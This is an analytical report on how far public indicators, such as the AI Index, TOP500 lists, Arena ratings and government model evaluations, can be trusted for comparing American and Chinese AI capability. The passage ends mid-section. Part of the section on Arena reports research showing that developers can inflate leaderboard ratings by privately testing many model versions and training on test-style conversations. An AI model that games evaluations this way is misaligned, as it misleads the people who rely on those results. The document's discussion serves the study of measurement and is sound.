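# How Reliable Are Public Indicators for Comparing National AI Capability?

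## What is being compared and how an indicator can mislead

National AI capability is a loose term for a country's strength in artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody can observe that strength directly, so governments, journalists and analysts rely on indicators, which are public numbers they treat as signs of it. Common ones include lists of supercomputers, counts of research papers, databases of startup funding, surveys of AI use among firms, and rankings that combine many such figures into one score per country. Most of the data, and most of the argument over it, concerns the United States and China.

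Public indicators of national AI capability often point in different directions, so they can't all be read as measures of the same thing. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) compiles many of them in its annual AI Index. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that China accounted for 17.8% of the world's AI papers and 74.2% of its AI patents, compared with 7.3% and 12.1% for the United States. But private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States, at $285.9 billion compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The two countries' best models were nearly level in March 2026, when the top American model led by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

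### Three senses of capability

Defining "capability" resolves some of the conflict. Frontier capability is the quality of the best AI models a country's organisations can build. Capacity is the computing power, money and skilled people a country can put into building and running AI. Diffusion is how widely and deeply its firms, government and population use AI. A country can score high on one and low on another. For example, many countries with no frontier models of their own have plenty of people using American or Chinese ones. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, makes a similar point about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models came close to the best American ones in early 2025. According to the note, DeepSeek's success showed that China could train competitive models but revealed little about computing infrastructure,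 investment or adoption across the Chinese economy.

Each of the common indicators stands for one of these senses, though people often read it as evidence for another.

| Indicator | What it counts | Sense it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of leading models | Results of each country's best models on the same tasks | Frontier capability |
| Notable models | Models that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand as important | Frontier capability |
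| TOP500 list | The fastest supercomputers that owners submit for ranking | Capacity |
| AI chips, clusters and data centres | Hardware, or the buildings that house it | Capacity |
| Papers and patents | Research output | Capacity (skilled people), often read as a forecast of frontier capability |
| Private AI investment | Recorded venture and other private funding of AI companies | Capacity |
| Military procurement records | Contracts in which armed forces buy AI | Diffusion, in one part of government |
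| Surveys of AI use | Firms or people who report using AI | Diffusion |
| Composite index | Many of the above, weighted and added | All of them, blended |

On this reading, papers and investment are two kinds of capacity, and a country can have much of one and little of the other. The models' similar performance is harder to reconcile with a 23-to-1 gap in funding. Either money buys much less frontier capability than expected, or the funding figure omits much of China's spending. Haag names one large omission, the investment funds of Chinese local governments, which a count of private money excludes by definition.

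Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A chip's FLOP/s depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Scientific computing usually needs 64 bits, while AI mostly needs only 16 or fewer. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, performs more than fifty times as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 64. To add up AI compute, the total processing power of chips suited to AI, analysts therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8 bits by the H100's. This conversion ignores memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 counts as about 15% of an H100 but is arguably the better chip for running a finished model.

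### Location, owner or user

Any comparison of countries also needs a rule for deciding what belongs to which country. The data centres of Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, show how the choice of rule can change the result. Satariano and Wu (2026), in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, reported that American and Chinese technology giants are both putting billions of dollars into Malaysian sites. The American cloud company Oracle is one of them. According to Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, people in the industry widely believe that most of Oracle's AI chips in Southeast Asia serve ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Oracle's chips in Johor would therefore count as Malaysian by location, American by owner and, if the industry belief is right, mostly Chinese by user.

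A data centre can reasonably be counted toward the country of its user, its host or its owner. Training a model takes access to chips, so the user matters most for frontier capability. The host country controls the land and electricity. The owner's government also has some power, because states can claim legal authority over their companies' conduct abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. These shares are rough, since the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, but they show that a data centre in one country may be subject to another government's authority.

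China's total also depends heavily on the counting rule. ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.8 million H100-equivalents are inside China and that Chinese firms can rent roughly another 1.0 million abroad, so counting by user adds more than half. The rented chips are the least certain part of the estimate, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million. Epoch AI's tally by owner excludes them, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use, so the problem extends well beyond China.

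Public records sometimes do not identify who owns or uses a data centre's chips, so the computing power cannot be credited to a country on that basis. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a campus in Johor with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, close to a third of the total ChinaTalk places inside China, and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Epoch AI works out the computing power from satellite images of the buildings and cooling equipment, but these do not show who signed the lease. In Indonesia, Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* names Oracle as owner and gives no user. These rentals are legal under US law, as Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, so there are no court cases to identify the parties either. The rentals are also getting bigger. In October 2026, Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, described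 a five-year agreement that would give the Chinese company Tencent about 100,000 advanced chips in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centres. The US agency that enforces chip export controls has only recently begun to map who rents which chips, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

Counts of papers and models have the same problem, though it is milder. Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author's institution is based there, so a joint American and Chinese model counts once for each country.

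### Four ways an indicator fails

The simplest way an indicator can mislead is by leaving out relevant items. A dataset's coverage is the share of relevant items it contains, and it can be very low. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the AI papers published in 2024. Haag estimates that the best-known public dataset of AI supercomputers covers 10 to 20% of the world total. Epoch AI's list of notable models is not meant to be complete, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is "not a census".

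Low coverage makes totals too small, but it does not by itself spoil a comparison. If a dataset contains a fifth of the American clusters and a fifth of the Chinese ones, the ratio between the two countries comes out right. Trouble starts with unequal coverage, when more is missing for one country than for the other:

observed ratio = true ratio × (coverage of A ÷ coverage of B)

Suppose country A has 500 units of computing power and country B has 100, a ratio of 5 to 1. A dataset that captures 60% of A's units and 20% of B's will list 300 for A and 20 for B, a ratio of 15 to 1. Readers could not detect this error from the dataset alone.

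The formula can also be used to estimate the true ratio from the observed one. In May 2025 Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China, an observed ratio of 5 to 1. The true ratio was 2.5 to 1 if Epoch found American clusters twice as reliably as Chinese ones, and 10 to 1 if the reverse was true. Epoch's dataset covers at most a fifth of the world's cluster performance, so its numbers alone can't rule out either case. The coverage figures have to come from an outside source, and getting them is usually the hard part.

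Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that the ownership tally does not explicitly model smuggled chips. If the tally misses all of these chips but counts every American one, the median estimate implies that the American lead looks 1.5 times its real size, so a true 6 to 1 would look like 9 to 1. At the low and high ends of the smuggling estimate, the lead would look about 1.2 or 2.2 times its real size.

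Gaps of this kind mostly make China look smaller. Stanford HAI says its count of open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub underrepresents China because many Chinese developers use domestic sites such as Gitee and GitCode. But American data can also be missing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish basic facts about their largest models, and Stanford HAI says it therefore cannot fully substantiate its recent comparison of the computing power behind American and Chinese models.

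An indicator can also be complete and still measure the wrong thing. The AI Index counts 5,427 data centres in the United States and 449 in China, a ratio of twelve to one. But a data centre can be a room of servers or a campus that draws as much power as a city, and Stanford HAI itself cautions that the counts capture neither size nor use. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 gigawatts in the United States, a ratio of a little over two to one. Their list for the rest of the world has just over 5,000 facilities, fewer than the AI Index counts in the United States alone, so the two sources evidently define a data centre differently. Total gigawatts don't measure AI capacity either, because they include machines that store photographs and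 run payrolls, and they don't show how much capacity is idle. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources stood unused, while Everlyn and colleagues call it a lazy assumption that the country's data centres are empty.

The same objection applies to grouping different kinds of machines together. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) separate public supercomputers, companies' private clusters and commercial cloud regions. They point out that a machine's place in a published ranking does not show that it is suitable for training AI models.

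The last failure is that once an indicator matters, the people who supply its data have a reason to change what they report. Some withhold data. By Haag's account, China stopped reporting its supercomputers to the TOP500 in 2023, which raises every other country's share of the list even if nobody builds a machine. Others look for a better score. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observed in 2023 that climbing the AI rankings had become official policy for many states. One index it examined, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, weighted ten indicators equally, so having a national AI strategy counted for as much as the population's rate of internet use. A government can write a strategy in a few months, much less time than it needs to connect its population.

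### Testing an old indicator

Indicators from around 2020 implied forecasts, and enough has happened since to check some of them. This requires an outcome measure that is more direct evidence of capability than the indicator itself. For frontier capability, that is the tested performance of each country's best models. For capacity, it is estimates of installed chips, and for diffusion, careful surveys or records of actual use. The outcome measure must cover the same sense of capability as the indicator, and it must not be built from the same kind of data. Checking a 2020 index based on paper counts against 2026 paper counts would mostly show that countries go on publishing at a similar rate.

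The old value has to be the one published at the time, because databases change later. The first edition of the 2026 AI Index credited the United States with 50 notable models in 2025 and China with 30. The web version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) now lists 59 and 35. The ratio has barely changed, but a researcher who mistook the current figures for the originals would be judging the 2026 index on information its first readers didn't have.

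The test should also be one that a poor indicator could fail. If an index ranked the United States first in 2020 and the country is still first in 2026, that is little evidence that the index is reliable, since a ranking by size of economy would have done as well. Countries that moved a long way up or down are more informative. Even a sound indicator can miss clearly, though, because conditions may change after the measurement. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a measure of China's capacity that was accurate in 2020 could not have included that.

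## Comparing the models themselves

The AI Index 2026 compares American and Chinese frontier capability with one number, a 2.7% American lead in March 2026. The lead was small on the underlying measure, but the percentage itself is almost meaningless. Other measures from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind.

### Where the 2.7% comes from

The figure appears in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) and comes from Arena, a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

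Ratings of this kind predict how often one model will beat another:

A's expected share of votes against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) ÷ 400))

A 39-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%. About five of every nine people comparing the two models would therefore prefer the American model's answer, and four the Chinese model's. Two equally rated models would split the votes evenly, and a model with a 400-point lead would win 91% of them.

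The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, its predictions would stay the same. The American model would still lead by 39 points and win 56% of votes, but the percentage gap would be 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 instead, the percentage gap would be 8.4%. Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem. 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10 degrees, because zero Celsius doesn't mean the absence of heat.

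The percentage also depends on which rating is the denominator. Stanford HAI compares the best closed model, which users can reach only through its owner's service, with the best open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. It gives the closed model's lead as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Both figures come from the same 49-point gap, divided by the higher rating in the first case and by the lower rating in the second.

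Converting the published gaps into expected votes makes them easier to compare over time.

| Date | Comparison on Arena | Lead in points | Published gap | Expected share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Best closed model over best open-weight model | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| August 2024 | Best closed model over best open-weight model | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| February 2025 | Best American model over best Chinese model | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
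| March 2026 | Best closed model over best open-weight model | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |
| March 2026 | Best American model over best Chinese model | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The Next Web (2026) compared the 2.7% gap in Arena ratings with the 23-to-1 gap in private investment and described the American lead in performance as "less than three percentage points". But percentage points measure the difference between two shares, and Arena ratings aren't shares. In shares of the vote, the lead was 56 to 44, or about 12 points. The comparison also makes American investment look nearly useless, which the data can't show. Dollars have a true zero and Arena ratings don't, so dividing one gap by the other is meaningless.

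### What Arena's voters reward

Anyone who uses Arena's site can vote, and voters choose their own questions. When both models can answer a question well, people vote according to taste, so a model that is much better at hard problems gets little credit for it. Stanford HAI lists answer length, style and the order in which the two answers appear as possible sources of bias unrelated to accuracy. The ratings behind the 2.7% already include Arena's statistical adjustment for style. Even so, the top 15 models on the text leaderboard in early 2026 spanned only about 46 points, and many of their margins of error overlapped.

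The rating also depends on decisions that Arena makes. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, point out that Arena does not publish its policy for pairing models or the full range of questions. They use 106,134 votes from June to August 2024 to show how much pairing can matter. The Claude models' share of all comparisons fell from 34.6% to 16.4% over that period, as new models joined the site and took up 57% of the later comparisons. The Claude models' win rate against the same opponents hardly changed once the researchers held the mix of Claude models constant. A share of comparisons is a cruder measure than a rating, but both depend on which models Arena decides to match.

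Companies can also tune their models for the leaderboard. Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers could test several private versions of a model on Arena. A developer that tests ten versions and publishes the best one gets a rating that is partly due to luck. The researchers also found that training on Arena-style conversations raises a model's results on Arena-style tests, so a high rating may partly reflect training for that kind of test.

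### Tests with right answers

The US government runs its own comparison at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The test used nine sets of problems in five fields: hacking and cyber defence, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

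CAISI combines the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model gets a capability level and each problem gets a difficulty level, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

chance of solving the problem = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(capability − difficulty)))

This is the same curve as Arena's, except that each model is matched against a problem instead of another model. CAISI finds the capability levels that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It puts these levels on a scale where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a given task.

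OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error just under 30 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

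DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The company chose which tests to report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results. Some of CAISI's results show why the choice of tests matters.

| Test | Kind of problem | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
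| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

The mathematics tests are saturated, meaning that the leading models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. An average based heavily on such tests will show a near tie even if the models differ in ability. Stanford HAI gives the example of two older OpenAI models that scored about 1 point apart on a widely used knowledge test and 9 points apart on a harder version.

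Keeping a test's questions private also matters, because developers may train a model, by accident or on purpose, on questions that are already public. The gap is wide on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench, neither of which is public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 tests, found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Secrecy isn't the whole explanation, however. The gap is as wide as anywhere on the hacking challenges, which are public, probably because the problems are hard.

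The next broad evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, gave China a somewhat better result. It found that GLM-5.2, the newest model from the Beijing company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it, in December 2025. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. On one of the saturated mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

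CAISI is not a neutral party. The institute's own description gives it a part in securing and advancing "American leadership in AI", so it has some reason to find a gap. Its method limits how far that could affect the results. It fixed its tests in advance, ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also reached similar results in cyber, the one field where the two can be compared. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, and CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind.

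### Months behind

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a rating, because zero months means no gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the analyst Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates this lag from scores compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score was 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind.

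That lag depends a lot on when it is measured. When Moonshot published the model's files on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It grew to 93 because another 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release shortens it, so China looks stronger in a comparison made just after a Chinese release than in one made just before. Gaps in points also depend on the date. In October, Artificial Analysis expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to cut the gap between open and closed models on its main index from 12 points to 3, according to 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). By early December, with newer closed models available, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

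Epoch AI avoids some of this by averaging over time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, and Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. The same number of points does not always correspond to the same number of months. Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in a later issue). Anthropic therefore gained 8 points in about ten weeks, compared with the four-month average for the same gap between open and closed models.

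The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This overlaps with the British institute's estimate of four to seven months for slightly older models. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Its figures are better evidence that the lag is narrowing than any comparison between two organisations' figures, because one team measured both periods.

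Most of these estimates compare open with closed models, but people often read them as comparisons of China with the United States. The two comparisons are close because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they are not identical. On Arena in March 2026, the top Chinese model scored 1,464 and the top open-weight model 1,454, so the top Chinese model must have been closed. Open-weight lags therefore overstate China's lag whenever a Chinese company keeps its best model closed. They also count from the release of a model's files, which can come after its launch. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it released the files, and counting from the launch cuts the lag from 64 days to 52. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, so American companies trail in open-weight models even though they lead overall.

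Public measures gave very different results for Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. In July 2026 it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking. Axios based the headline of *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on results like this one. A week later, Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported a joint British and American government test in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. On Raschka's measure, the model was 95 days behind when its files were released. These results are compatible because they measure different things. People liked Kimi K3's answers about as much as those of a recent American flagship, but the model was much worse at hacking and about three months behind on a broad mix of tests.

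Price adds another source of disagreement. Axios noted that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Chinese models therefore rank higher on value for money than on ability alone. Price matters more for diffusion, since cheap models spread faster, than for frontier capability, which concerns the best model at any price. *The state of open source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, concludes that open models have caught up on "capability and price". However, Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish, still puts open models 4.4 months behind in ability.

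| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model with closed models, many tests | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, many tests | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, many tests | About 6 months |
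| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, many tests | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, models from the first half of 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

### Counting notable models

Another way to compare countries is to count their notable models. Epoch AI's criteria for choosing them include an advance on the state of the art, historical significance and a high number of citations. The AI Index's totals for 2025 rose from 50 American and 30 Chinese models in the PDF to 59 and 35 on Stanford HAI's web page, probably because Epoch AI added models to its list. The PDF used the list as of 12 February 2026, and in it Stanford HAI warns that Epoch AI keeps adding both new and old models.

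Assuming no models were removed from the list, the February version contained 85% of the American models and 86% of the Chinese models in the later version. Because coverage was nearly equal, the ratio between the countries held steady while both totals rose by a sixth or more. Revisions can do more damage to claims about change over time, because Epoch AI has always had the least time to fill in the most recent year. The AI Index reported 95 notable models worldwide in 2025, down from 98 in 2024. Nine more American models and five more Chinese ones would turn that fall into a rise, unless the 2024 count has grown too.

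The count is also higher for companies that release models often. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19 notable models in 2025, Google with 12, Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with 7, but in March 2026 Anthropic was first on Arena and OpenAI was fourth. A country could raise its count by splitting one line of models into several versions, without improving its best model. So the count is a reasonable indicator of how much model-building goes on in a country, but a poor measure of frontier capability.

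### Models that outsiders can't test

Laboratories also have models stronger than the ones they release, and public comparisons miss these. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company wanted to give the defenders a head start before attackers had similar models.

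CAISI's July results include Mythos Preview, which is not open to the public, so they show how much a public comparison can leave out. On a test of building attacks against the software engine in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best public American model scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. GLM-5.2's score is about half the best American score if only public models are counted, but less than two-fifths if Mythos Preview is included.

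The effect on the lag depends on how long each side waits before it releases a model:

true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

If American laboratories held their models for three months on average before release and Chinese laboratories held theirs for one, a public lag of three months would mean a true lag of five. If both waited equally long, the public lag would equal the true lag. Nobody outside the laboratories knows these delays. Mythos Preview is a clear case of an American company holding a model back, but Chinese companies may do the same without announcing it.

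By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. They work for a competitor of Z.ai and were arguing that GLM-5.3's safeguards were too weak, so they had a reason to emphasize its abilities. CAISI also found on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cyber. That assessment and the joint test of Kimi K3 covered only cyber, so CAISI's latest broad comparison is its July report on GLM-5.2.

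### The outcome measure for frontier capability

The lag in months on broad tests is the best available outcome measure for checking older indicators of frontier capability. It has a true zero, and it stays meaningful when testers replace saturated tests with harder ones. A fair estimate for 2026 is that China's best released models trail those of the United States by three to eight months. CAISI's estimates at the upper end deserve more weight because they compare the two countries directly and include private tests. But they are older than the others, and Chinese companies have since released stronger models. Arena is still useful for checking which models users prefer, as long as the gap is expressed in shares of votes.

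A range five months wide can refute a 2020 indicator that implied Chinese models would be ahead by 2026, or several years behind, but it can't distinguish an indicator that implied a four-month lag from one that implied seven. Most countries have no model near the frontier to test, so their lag can't be estimated this way. The range also covers only released models, so the true lag could fall outside it by as much as the difference in how long each country's laboratories hold their models back.

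## The TOP500 list and China's absence and return

The TOP500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, is the longest public record of national computing capacity. In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine took first place from the United States, and the Associated Press (2026) noted that people sometimes treat the list as a measure of a nation's technological strength. But the number of Chinese machines on the list fell from 227 in November 2019 to 18 in November 2026, when LineShine was still first. Chinese operators had largely stopped submitting new machines, so the list reflects their willingness to submit machines as well as their computing power.

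### How a machine gets onto the list

The list began in June 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The compilers made a second list that November, found the comparison useful, and have published one every June and November since. Taking part is voluntary. A machine's operator runs a test and sends the organisers the result with a description of the hardware.

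The test is Linpack (HPL). The machine solves n linear equations with n unknowns, and its score is the number of operations this takes divided by the time:

score = (⅔n³ + 2n²) ÷ seconds taken

The operator chooses n. Larger problems usually give better scores because the processors spend more time calculating and less exchanging data, so operators tend to fill the machine's memory. When n is 10 million, the problem takes about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations. At 2.198 exaflop/s (billion billion operations per second), LineShine would finish in about five minutes. The program then puts the answer back into the equations and checks that the error is tiny. Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic, so a machine can't gain speed by using fewer bits and returning a rough answer.

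The TOP500 list counts each entry as one system, whether it is a national laboratory's flagship or a row of servers at an internet company. A country's share of systems can therefore differ a lot from its share of performance. In November 2019, China had 45% of the systems and 31.9% of the combined performance, while the United States had 24% of the systems and 37.8% of the performance, according to TOP500 (2019).

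A machine also drops off the list when enough faster ones are added. The 500th system ran at 1.32 petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s) in November 2020, according to TOP500 (2020), and at 2.66 petaflop/s in June 2026. In TOP500's records, one Lenovo cluster that scored 2.46 petaflop/s throughout ranked 157th in November 2020 and 372nd three years later. By June 2026 it was too slow to qualify. A country that submits nothing new therefore loses systems from the list over time, even if it never switches a machine off.

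### China's count, edition by edition

China's count on the TOP500 list rose from 37 systems in the summer of 2015 to 109 that November, according to eWeek's *China Makes Its Move in Supercomputers*. Some of the 72 added systems must have been new, but a jump that large in one edition suggests that Chinese manufacturers had also started submitting more of the machines they sold. One of them, Sugon, had 49 systems on the November list. China tied the United States in November 2016, at 171 systems each, according to NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science. Two years later it had 227, Digital Engineering 24/7 reported. The count fell to 219 in June 2019 and returned to its peak of 227 that November.

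The later counts also come from TOP500, some through its own announcements and others through reports on individual editions, including insideHPC's *New TOP500 HPC List* (2023), the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

| Edition | Chinese systems | American systems |
|---|---|---|
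| November 2019 | 227 | 118 |
| November 2020 | 212 | 113 |
| June 2021 | 186 | 123 |
| November 2021 | 173 | 150 |
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 |
| November 2022 | 162 | 126 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 |
| November 2023 | 104 | 161 |
| June 2024 | 80 | 168 |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 175 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting to the TOP500. Some say 2016 and others 2019. Haag and TechSpot (2026) say 2023, and The Express Tribune (2026) implies the same year by calling LineShine the country's first listing in three years.

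Separating flagship machines from ordinary ones mostly resolves the disagreement. China's two machines in the top ten of November 2020 were Sunway TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A, which Data Center Dynamics dates to 2016 and 2017. No new Chinese machine reached the top ten until LineShine, so 2016 is about right for flagships. It is wrong for other machines, because China's total grew by 56 systems between November 2016 and November 2019.

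Chinese submissions continued after 2019. China had 173 systems on the list in both November 2021 and June 2022, and because newcomers push slower machines off in every edition, some new Chinese systems were probably still arriving. The organisers had already remarked on the decline in June 2021, writing in TOP500's *Fugaku Holds Top Spot, Exascale Remains Elusive* that China had fewer systems than they would normally expect and that they had no definitive proof of why.

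In June 2024 TOP500 stated that China "did not report a single new machine", as quoted in insideHPC's *At ISC 2024* (2024). China added none in November 2024 either, according to TOP500's *El Capitan achieves top spot, Frontier and Aurora follow behind*. Judging by the lists, ordinary submissions ended between mid-2022 and mid-2024, so 2023 is a reasonable date. By June 2023, however, China's count was already 93 below its peak.

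China's total fell quickly in large part because new systems push older ones off the list. In November 2023, 45 new systems joined and 45 old ones dropped out, according to TOP500. China's total fell by 30, so at least two-thirds of the machines that dropped out were Chinese. System counts also fluctuate for countries that never withdrew. The American total fell from 150 to 126 in the first half of 2022 and was back at 150 a year later.

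### The machines China kept back

While China's count on the list was falling, it was building some of the fastest computers in the world. Its first exascale system, one that exceeds an exaflop/s, ran in 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics. The American machine Frontier became the first exascale system on the list in June 2022. By then China had completed prototypes of three exascale systems (a new Sunway machine, Tianhe-3 and one from Sugon), according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. Their developers disclosed less about them than the list requires.

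China probably stopped submitting data to the TOP500 because its relations with the United States had worsened. A Chinese scientist involved in the work gave this reason and said submissions had "halted indefinitely", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. The scientist spoke anonymously, but the explanation fits the timing, since the US government had restricted exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021. An entry on the list also describes a machine's processors and names its maker, which could help American officials choose further targets for restrictions.

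Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, estimated in 2023 that China had at least three exascale systems running at 1.3 to 1.7 exaflop/s and another at 2 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. China's own ranking doesn't account for these missing machines. The systems on its 2024 Top 100 had a combined speed of 1.406 exaflop/s, barely up from 1.398 a year earlier and less than the speed of some of Dongarra's machines individually.

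His figures make it possible to work out how much a decision to submit can change a country's share:

new share = (country's listed performance + unlisted performance) ÷ (list total + unlisted performance)

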